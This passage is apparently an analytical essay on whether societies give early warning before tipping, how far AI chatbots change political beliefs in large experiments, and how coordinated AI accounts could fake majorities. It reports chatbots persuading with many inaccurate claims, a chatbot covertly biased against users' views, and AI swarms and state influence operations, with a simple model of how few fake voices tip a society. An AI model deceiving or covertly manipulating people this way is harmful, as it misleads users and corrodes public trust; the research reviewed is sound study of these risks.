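Other evidence does suggest growing social trouble. Violence increased toward the end of three of the periods, and in southwestern Colorado it peaked after wealth inequality did. Climate alone explains the transformations poorly, since maize harvests often failed without a collapse, and in one period building declined before the great drought of the mid-1100s. These societies could have been under mounting strain even if the tree counts did not measure it.

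The one transformation without a warning was also the largest in eight centuries. Late in the 1200s, the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. Autocorrelation and variance had moved erratically in the decades before, so anyone relying on them for warning would have missed the change. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that outside forces, including a worsening climate, caused the departure, though they allow that the record may have been too short and noisy to show a signal. If a rise in the indicators is evidence of lost resilience and the lack of a rise is evidence of an outside shock, it is hard to see which result in a single period would count against the theory.

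### A collapse and a managed change

A different measure did rise before that departure. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compared the Mesa Verde area, which was part of the abandoned region, with the Zuni area to its south. More than 20,000 people left Mesa Verde after a period of violence. At Zuni, the whole population moved from small groups of houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms between about 1260 and 1300, with no direct evidence of violence.

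The researchers counted the rooms in more than 2,500 dwellings and grouped the dwellings into communities. Their dates were accurate only to about 50 years, too coarse to calculate autocorrelation, so they measured how unequal communities were in size at any one time, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient rose steeply before both changes and peaked higher at Mesa Verde.

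Variation among communities can come from lasting differences between places that have nothing to do with a threshold, as Masuda's work on spatial signals showed, so it is not in itself evidence of slow recovery. At Zuni, variation rose because a few villages became very large before 1275 while most stayed small. Those villages were early examples of the towns that everyone would soon live in, so the indicator may have recorded the start of the change rather than an advance sign of it. At Mesa Verde, variation rose sharply in the late 1000s, about two centuries before the area emptied, and stayed high.

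Spielmann and colleagues think institutions explain why the outcomes differed. Buildings for restricted use fell from 47% of Zuni's communal structures to none in the last quarter of the 1200s, while open plazas took over. At Mesa Verde, the share was still 44% shortly before people left. This interpretation is reasonable, but two cases can't show that open plazas prevent collapse. The same indicator rose before a disaster and before an orderly reorganization, so a rise alone can't be used to predict which will follow.

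### Why the age of a state is not a measure of slowing

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses data on hundreds of premodern states. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* gives the number as 324, spread over five millennia. The paper applies survival analysis, a method from research on human ageing, to estimate the risk that a state which has reached a given age will end soon afterwards. For example, if 200 states reach the age of 50 and 10 of them end within the next decade, the risk at that age is 5% per decade. If 80 reach 150 and 12 end within the next decade, the risk has risen to 15%.

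In the real data, the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. The researchers present this as the first quantitative support for the idea that states lose resilience as they age. The pattern fits that idea, but the data included only each state's lifespan, not how quickly it recovered from a bad harvest or a lost battle. Risk would also rise with age if recovery never slowed but the shocks grew, for example because a rich old state attracted stronger invaders.

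States that lasted only a few years are less likely to have left a record, which would make young states look safer than they were. The levelling off could mean that states stop ageing, or that the weaker ones had already ended. The study's base rate by age is useful for forecasting, but it does not measure critical slowing down.

### Signals before Halloween

Social media can provide enough frequent, clean readings for the indicators to detect a build-up of activity, as they did with the holiday hashtags that Kuehn and colleagues tracked in 2009. The hashtag for the singer Michael Jackson, who died suddenly in June of that year, spiked without any earlier sign, as theory predicts for an outside shock.

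However, no society was losing stability before Halloween. Talk about the holiday died away afterwards, with no second stable state and no hysteresis. The same signals before a protest might therefore mean only that people were discussing a date they all knew, such as an election or an announced march. Kuehn and colleagues note that someone who did not know about Halloween, and saw only the data from the weeks before it, could not be sure that the spike would come.

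Near a bifurcation where a stable state vanishes, variance should grow as 1 divided by the square root of the remaining distance to the bifurcation. Before Halloween and Christmas, the measured variance grew roughly as 1 divided by the remaining time, which matches some other types of bifurcation. The growth before Thanksgiving fitted neither pattern. Since the holidays involved no known bifurcation, even a good match with a theoretical curve is weak evidence that one is approaching.

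### Vaccine opinions before the Disneyland outbreak

Opinion about vaccines is a better candidate for a real tipping point, because people follow each other's example. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, studied the years around a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Their model of opinion is

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(−ω + I + δ(2x − 1))

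where x is the share of people who favour vaccination, κ is how fast people copy each other, ω is how risky the vaccine seems compared with the disease, I is the share of people infected, and δ is the strength of social norms. Norms favour whichever side has the majority.

If there is no disease and almost everyone favours the vaccine, a small group of opponents shrinks at the rate κ(δ − ω). When the perceived risk ω reaches δ, norms can no longer hold the majority together and support collapses. This recovery rate falls linearly as ω rises, so it has halved when ω is halfway to the threshold. In the equation dx/dt = μ − x², the recovery rate has fallen by only 29% at the halfway point, so the vaccine model's kind of threshold would give more warning. However, as support falls, outbreaks begin and the disease looks more frightening, so people may return to the vaccine before support collapses.

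Pananos and colleagues tested this with measles-related tweets from March 2011 to October 2016. In one set of 27,906 tweets with exact coordinates, paid workers judged whether each favoured or opposed vaccines. In two much larger sets, located by what users had written in their profiles, software made the judgement, with an accuracy of roughly 80% to 90%. The researchers counted tweets per day and left out the burst of attention during the outbreak itself. These are the trends before it:

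| Tweets | Variance | Autocorrelation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| For vaccines, California | rose | rose | rose |
| For vaccines, US, by coordinates | rose | rose | no rise |
| For vaccines, US, by profile | rose | no rise | rose |
| Against vaccines, California | rose | no rise | fell |
| Against vaccines, US, by coordinates | rose | rose | fell |
| Against vaccines, US, by profile | rose | no rise | fell |

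In Californian tweets in favour of vaccines, all three indicators rose as the theory predicts, then fell after the outbreak, as they should if the population had moved away from a threshold. The fall is also evidence against the growth of Twitter having caused the earlier rise. Google searches for "measles" and "MMR", the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, showed much the same rise and fall, more strongly in California than nationally.

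Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Variance rose in all six sets of tweets, but variance can rise for many reasons, and autocorrelation rose in only three. With weekly instead of daily counts, the autocorrelation of tweets in favour of vaccines showed no trend or tended to fall. Pananos and colleagues suggest that online attention fades too quickly for weekly data to capture its memory. (The falling coefficient of variation among opponents is less of a problem, because their average number was growing and the model predicts the same fall.)

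A real threshold would produce some of this inconsistency. When the researchers simulated their model moving toward a threshold and back, each indicator rose and then fell in only about two thirds of the runs. Someone monitoring only one indicator would therefore miss the pattern about a third of the time, even if the theory were exactly right.

California never crossed the supposed threshold, so nobody knows how close it was. The share of kindergarten children with the vaccine fell between 2010 and 2014 and then recovered, which supports the idea that the population moved toward the threshold and then away from it. But the vaccination rate already showed the decline, so it is unclear how much warning the tweets would have added. The researchers knew when the outbreak had happened before they looked for signals. They did not compare California with a real population whose opinions were stable,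 though they did simulate outbreaks far from the threshold, where the indicators stayed flat.

A stronger test would use a place that did cross a tipping point. In England and Wales, uptake of the whooping cough vaccine fell as low as 30% in the 1970s, but that was before Twitter existed, so the same kind of data isn't available.

### When social media records the wrong thing

*Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (Olajide, Lutscher and Smith?, 2026) tested social media as a source of warnings in simulations, where the right answer is known. In the model, a disease's reproduction number gradually rises past 1, and infections jump some time afterwards. People post about the disease and react to each other's posts, but the posts do not affect how it spreads. The researchers generated 300 records for each kind and strength of random noise and measured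 performance with the AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For social media posts, most AUC values were barely above the chance level of 0.5, and the best was about 0.62. In the records leading up to the jump, the indicators rose in only 39% to 68% of cases, depending on the noise. The social media signal was still poor when only reported patients could post about the disease. Reported infections worked better. When noise grew in proportion to the number of people, the variance of reported infections had a nearly perfect AUC, though their autocorrelation still did poorly.

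The model assumes that everyone uses social media in the same way, and the researchers tried only one main set of values for the disease. Still, it may help explain why Pananos and colleagues found more evidence of early warning signals. The tweets they studied expressed the opinion that was supposed to tip, whereas the simulated posts only commented on a disease that was spreading for other reasons. With political unrest, people might post a lot about food prices without revealing much about whether they are becoming willing to defy the government.

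### Financial crashes

Markets produce more data than any other part of society, with prices recorded many times a second, and crashes are common enough to compare, but the findings conflict. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions, yet Rising Variability Could Signal Systemic Risk* describes a pattern that would fit noise-induced tipping.

Trading may also make slowing hard to see in prices. If prices recovered from shocks slowly and predictably, traders could profit by betting on the recovery, and their trades would speed it up, which would tend to remove the signal.

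Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, asked why some studies find the indicators effective and others don't. They used high-frequency data on the yen's exchange rates with the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc. To guard against false alarms from a single indicator, they counted a warning only if autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations all rose significantly together and reached appreciable levels. They also searched for the settings that worked best on their data, so those settings need to be tested on other data before anyone can rely on them.

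*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* examines how European stock markets influence each other. The researchers mapped which markets' movements helped predict those of others, and found that the network switched rapidly between tightly clustered and loosely connected phases before market shifts. They consider the shifts predictable, but they first noticed the pattern by inspecting the graphs, and a pattern is easier to find after a crash than to recognize in time to act.

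### Political unrest

None of these studies tested critical slowing down as a warning of political unrest before the unrest happened. The archaeologists, like Pananos and colleagues, worked backwards from changes they already knew about, and Olajide and colleagues used simulated data. Braha grouped years into phases by how much unrest there was, which does not measure how quickly a country recovers.

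Simulations suggest that it would be worth testing for warning signals in real societies. In *Predicting the Time and Place of Critical Transitions in Socio-Cognitive Systems*, Niehorster-Cook, Dohnke and colleagues (2025) simulated people who align their behaviour with one another, as they might in a riot or revolution. In networks of different sizes and shapes, warning signals appeared before sudden shifts and indicated where in the network the shifts would start. But the simulations included no government trying to stop people, and the researchers could record everyone at every step, which they could not do in a real society.

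Kuehn and colleagues consider it an open problem whether early warning signals precede events that nobody knows about in advance. They write that proving Egypt's 2011 revolution was foreseeable is "far beyond the reach of current research". One obstacle is that revolutions are hard to date. Tunisia's could date from Bouazizi's self-immolation or from Ben Ali's flight four weeks later. A rise in variance between those events would be an early warning only if the revolution is dated from Ben Ali's flight.

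## How far AI can change what individuals believe

Before AI persuasion could push a fragile society past a threshold, it would have to change individual people's minds. This step is the easiest to test, and researchers have run large randomized experiments on it.

Persuasion occurs when a message changes what someone believes or wants. Exposure means only that the message reached them, and a million people may scroll past a post that changes nobody's mind. Deception gives people a false belief, either through false claims or by hiding who is speaking and why. A doctor who talks a patient into a vaccine persuades without deceiving. Mobilization gets people to act, often on views they already hold. Convincing a taxi driver that ministers are stealing the fuel subsidy does not by itself get him to a demonstration, but a friend's offer of a lift may do so without changing his opinions.

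### Nine minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points. That could mean that everyone moved about nine points, or that about one person in eleven went from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

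Reading a single AI-written message also changed people's views, though less than a conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message moved people by 6.1 points if OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points if the larger GPT-4.5 did. Conversation moved people about three points more with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what raises the effect:

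| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| Choosing, from at least 12 possible replies, the one a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on transcripts of successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
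| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Personalization added less than one point in every test, although many warnings about AI propaganda assume it will be the main danger. Model size mattered more, but how developers trained a model after its main training run could outweigh size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Choosing among replies raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A small group with little money could therefore have a persuasive AI without any large company's permission.

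The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they began by disagreeing, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

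The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of trying to say so much. But the result also suggests that listeners did not penalize falsehoods. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out.

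*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 132 ordinary online workers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

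The debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. The AI's advantage in these contests was the volume of text it could produce. A movement with thousands of trained volunteers could presumably produce a similar amount, but it would have to find, train and keep them.

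### Votes, petitions and donations

Opinions about candidates should be harder to change than opinions about policies people have seldom considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points.

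Some people also changed their stated vote. In the US, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation with an AI, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, conversations favoring the Liberal leader Mark Carney raised his share by 5.0 points, and those favoring the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his by 7.2. Poilievre's gain shrank to 2.5 points when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence. The effects may be smaller in the US because voters already knew so much about Trump from his earlier presidency.

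The American chatbots mostly persuaded opponents of the candidate they promoted, but they raised the stated likelihood of voting only among that candidate's supporters, by 2.4 points for Harris and 2.6 for Trump. These are statements of intention, and Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The AI was also more than three times as effective as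 professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and method, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Instructing the model to supply facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

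This matters for unrest because a protest needs people to act, and many potential protesters already dislike the government, so an AI would not have to change their view of it. But the experiment measured whether people signed a petition, which takes a minute and carries little risk in Britain, and is much easier than facing the police.

### What remains after a month

In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks. The video had almost the same effect, 0.35 points at first and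 0.20 later. The share of people who supported the policy at all rose by about 13 percentage points at first, but the gain later shrank to about 5.

AI persuasion faded about as fast as persuasion by a good video. Scientific American reports that many participants in the election experiments still felt persuaded a month later. An effect that loses roughly half its strength in a month would matter most just before an election or a march. To change a country's opinion for years, someone would probably have to keep persuading people, and it is unclear whether the effects would add up.

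### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Paid study participants cannot easily avoid the argument, whereas ordinary users encounter it only if they bring up politics or let the chatbot do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to the platform. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of the chatbot.

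For eight weeks, one version of a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and after the eight weeks some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Someone in the middle of public opinion would move to about the 51st percentile in the first case and the 64th in the second. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

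The hidden instruction had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, for two reasons. Only about half of the users had even one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side, and the effect on those users was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden version was less persuasive because the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views moved no further. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect.

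To increase exposure, the researchers chose a topic that touches on jobs and money. After five weeks, too few people had encountered the argument, so they added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. Ordinary users may raise politics even less often. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, just before the final month of the midterm campaign, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

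Users of the biased version were also slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that made its chatbot more biased would risk losing customers. This risk protects users less where a government controls which chatbots they can use, because suspicious users could not switch to a better one. Noticing an attempt to persuade also does not stop it from working, since participants recognized the open conversation as one and were still persuaded.

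The experiment's results may underestimate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, deliberately kept it restrained, and did not train it to persuade. The results may also overestimate the danger, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject on which few Americans have fixed opinions. The experiment took place in a stable country in an ordinary summer. During a currency collapse or a contested election, people might ask chatbots about politics far more often, but they would also hear about it from everyone else.

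### Rivals, reach and cost

The participants in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time, whereas voters in real campaigns hear from opposing sides. If two parties ran equally persuasive chatbots, their effects would roughly cancel among voters reached by both, and the party that reached more people would have the advantage. A ruling party that could block its rival's chatbot would therefore benefit even if its own was mediocre.

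A small effect can also matter if it reaches many people. If a chatbot used by 10 million voters changed the votes of 1% of them, that would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. This calculation shows only what is possible, because the field experiment's 1-point estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining one supporter. An advertising campaign on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If each conversation raises the chance of support by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained after five weeks, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations. The table gives their estimates, with one extra line for a different assumption about video advertisements.

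| Method | Cost per person reached | Supporters gained per 1,000 people reached | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 50 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment to each person | $2.64 | 50 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 50 | $48 |
| Video advertisement that keeps 1% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 0.5 | $100 |
| Video advertisement that keeps 14% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 7 | $7 |

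The chatbot looks cheaper than advertisements only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its full survey effect in real life and that advertisements would keep 1% of theirs. The 1% was the guess of the most pessimistic of 12 experts, and the median guess was 14%. Advertisements become cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods once they keep more than about 2%. The researchers chose the low figure because campaign advertising usually has tiny effects. That caution is reasonable, but they didn't reduce their estimate for the chatbot, and after the field experiment of 2026 that seems necessary too.

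The number of people willing to talk is a tighter limit than money. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters, or 0.04% of those who saw it. A chatbot inside an app people already use daily would avoid the recruitment problem but face the shortage of openings that Velez and colleagues found. Accounts that post publicly do not need anyone to agree to a conversation, and they can also influence people by faking widespread agreement.

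### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far larger than corrections of such beliefs usually achieve. Velez and colleagues report a smaller average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine earlier and later trials.

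AI's success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories is surprising because many psychologists had thought that these theories meet emotional or social needs that evidence cannot address. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why it worked by removing one possible cause at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The effect persisted when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies or told the AI to inform instead of persuade. A single tailored message also worked. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts and arguments.

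Trust in a seemingly neutral machine therefore cannot be the main explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do as well as the AI if they had comparable evidence at hand, but few have it when a friend brings up an obscure claim about a plane crash. This fits the contest with the debaters, where the AI's lead also came from how much information it could supply.

AI could help steady a society by answering each person's particular reason for believing a rumour, since rumours can start bank runs and ethnic riots. The UK AI Security Institute found a milder benefit when people used chatbots for ordinary research on political issues. They gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine, even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive.

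The benefit depends on who controls the AI. In other experiments, AI has persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and some suspected conspiracies are real. A corrupt government could use the same method to talk citizens out of correctly believing that officials were stealing from them. Limited exposure is probably an even bigger problem for correcting false beliefs, because the people most convinced by a rumour have little reason to consult a machine that will dispute it.

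### Where the experiments have not gone

Almost all of this evidence comes from Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, none of which is a fragile society. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, reported no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots from any low-income country. Their trial covers about 3,000 university students in Benin around the April 2026 presidential election and runs until June 2027. About 2,000 of the students get access to chatbots through WhatsApp, and the other 1,000 get nothing. The trial measures political knowledge, voting and trust in institutions. In Brazil, the University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* project planned WhatsApp conversations during the October 2026 elections for people who doubted the electoral system.

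It is hard to predict how results from rich countries would apply elsewhere. People with few other sources of information might be easier to persuade, and a weak press would provide fewer competing messages. But only 32% of people in Benin have internet access, according to the trial's registration, and people who have learned to distrust official sources may also distrust a chatbot. University students probably have better internet access than most of the population.

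None of these experiments measured whether talking to an AI makes someone more willing to join an illegal march, a riot or an armed group. Petition signing is the closest substitute. Researchers could ask people what they would do in an imagined crisis, but answers given in safety may predict little about how people behave when facing soldiers. An experiment that recruited rioters would be unethical.

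The experiments also tried to change participants' own opinions, votes or gifts, not what they expected other people to do. In Kuran's and Lohmann's theories, those expectations can decide whether a revolt happens even if private opinions stay the same. A chatbot that convinced a frightened shopkeeper that half his street would march tomorrow might matter more than one that made him dislike the president a little more, but a 0-to-100 rating of policies would not detect that effect.

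## Fake majorities made by coordinated AI accounts

People who are close to joining a protest may join if they come to expect a larger turnout, even if their opinion of the government stays the same. Beliefs about what other people think or will do can change behaviour on their own. For a study published in 2020, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 married men in Riyadh. Most privately supported women working outside the home, and most underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure, and 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

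The information in that study was true, but artificial accounts could influence the same kind of belief with false information, by making it look as if many independent people agree. This is called synthetic consensus. It works differently from the persuasion that the chatbot experiments measured, because people can reject every claim the accounts make and still conclude that they are outnumbered.

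### Why a few fake voices matter more near a threshold

The conformity model from earlier, m = tanh(Km + H), can include fake voices. Suppose a share w of the voices people hear comes from fake accounts that all want change. People then perceive an average attitude of (1 − w)m + w instead of m, and the model becomes

m = tanh(K[(1 − w)m + w] + H)

With peer pressure K = 1.5 and no hardship (H = 0), the calm state vanishes when fake accounts make up about 9% of the voices. The same share of real people permanently committed to change would have this effect, but fake accounts are much easier to create than committed people. With hardship at H = 0.15, only 12% of people want change and the society still looks calm, but fake accounts need to make up only about 2.5% of the voices to tip it. Because of hysteresis, the society then stays in its new state even if the operators delete every account.

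Fake accounts have only a temporary effect where peer pressure is too weak to create a threshold. With K = 0.9 and no hardship, a 9% share of fake voices raises dissent from 50% to 68%, but dissent falls back once the accounts disappear.

An unpopular government could also use this method to keep people quiet. If the 9% of voices that are fake praise the existing order, the hardship needed to end the calm rises from 0.21 to 0.27 when K = 1.5.

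These figures hold only if people give a fake voice as much weight as a real one, which is the most doubtful assumption in the argument.

### What would make a swarm different from a botnet

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties. The swarm's agents have persistent identities and memory, and they coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms.

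Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) mostly repeat the same content on fixed scripts to make it look popular. Platforms often catch them because the accounts behave too much alike. Each account in an AI swarm would have its own history and manner, so this kind of detection would work less well.

The article describes its harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. Some of them have more evidence behind them than others:

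| Claimed harm | Evidence the article offers | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| People across political camps see a false majority and follow it | People take cues from their peers, and simple botnets already fake popularity | AI accounts would do this much better, and opinions would move as a result |
| Swarms tip norms into antidemocratic action | The naming game with a committed minority, and the role of peripheral users in the Gezi Park protests | Artificial accounts can take the place of the committed players or the peripheral users |
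| Fabricated text gets into the training data of AI models | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit | The models' answers then change what the public believes |
| Mass harassment drives critics out of public life | Ordinary trolling, as a comparison | Thousands of adaptive AI personas would be far harder to withstand |
| Doubts about courts and elections make emergency rule acceptable | Trust in institutions is already falling | Swarms could deepen the doubts enough to matter |

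The evidence is strongest for the individual components, such as AI's ability to write convincing text. The article gives no example of a swarm changing a population's beliefs.

The main historical example Schroeder and colleagues use is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They say that changing opinions was not the agency's only aim, and that AI could remove the cost and slowness of human operators. But producing more posts faster would not be enough to reach the other 99% of users. A swarm of AI accounts would also have to win an audience, so the argument depends more on the claims that swarms can adapt and join communities than on those about volume.

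The article also describes some limits. If people suspect that much of what they read online is artificial, they may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets. Platforms would lose money if users left in large numbers, which gives them a reason to intervene. But some operators may welcome being caught, because discovery makes people doubt genuine voices too.

### Campaigns seen so far

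Nobody has yet clearly observed a fully autonomous swarm operating at scale. That is the conclusion of Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper from October 2026 on the risks for Africa. They arrange AI-enabled campaigns on a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of artificial personas with different identities.
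3. Agents adjust their messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The documented campaigns mostly belong on the first two levels. In one state-backed campaign described in the October paper, the operators produced more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. According to the paper, the most immediate danger is likely to be mixed operations, in which AI supplies volume and translation while people supply local knowledge, judgement and trusted accounts.

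On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used the company's models. The Russian operators ran a fake research platform aimed at Latin America, and much of their activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under false bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted.

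However, AI does not seem to explain the Russian operation's reach. The operators used OpenAI's models mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using the models to make campaign content. The platform's employees in Latin America apparently did not know that they were working for a Russian group. Because they believed in their work, they probably did more for the platform's credibility than artificial accounts could have.

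The size of a network is also a poor measure of its influence. In August 2026 the social media company X reported finding 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, and press coverage concentrated on their posts against AI data centres. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, only about 200 of the accounts, or 0.1%, posted against AI, and their followers numbered in the thousands.

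Researchers at Clemson University measured influence by tracking how fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, moved through social media and into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* by saying that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about instead of what they believe. A search shows that someone was curious about a story, which a count of posts cannot show, but it does not show that the person believed the story or thought that others did.

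AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question. The lack of observed swarms is also weaker evidence against them than it would be for a more visible threat, because a company can see misuse of its own models but not of a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. The October paper cites experiments in which small downloadable models produced political messages in the voices of different personas on ordinary computers, though nobody has tested them in a real campaign.

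### How AI agents tip one another

Researchers have studied tipping in groups made up entirely of AI agents, which lets them control all the conditions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) adapted the naming game for language models, with agents trying to match letters instead of names for a face. Each agent saw only its own last few rounds and had no information that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also settled on one.

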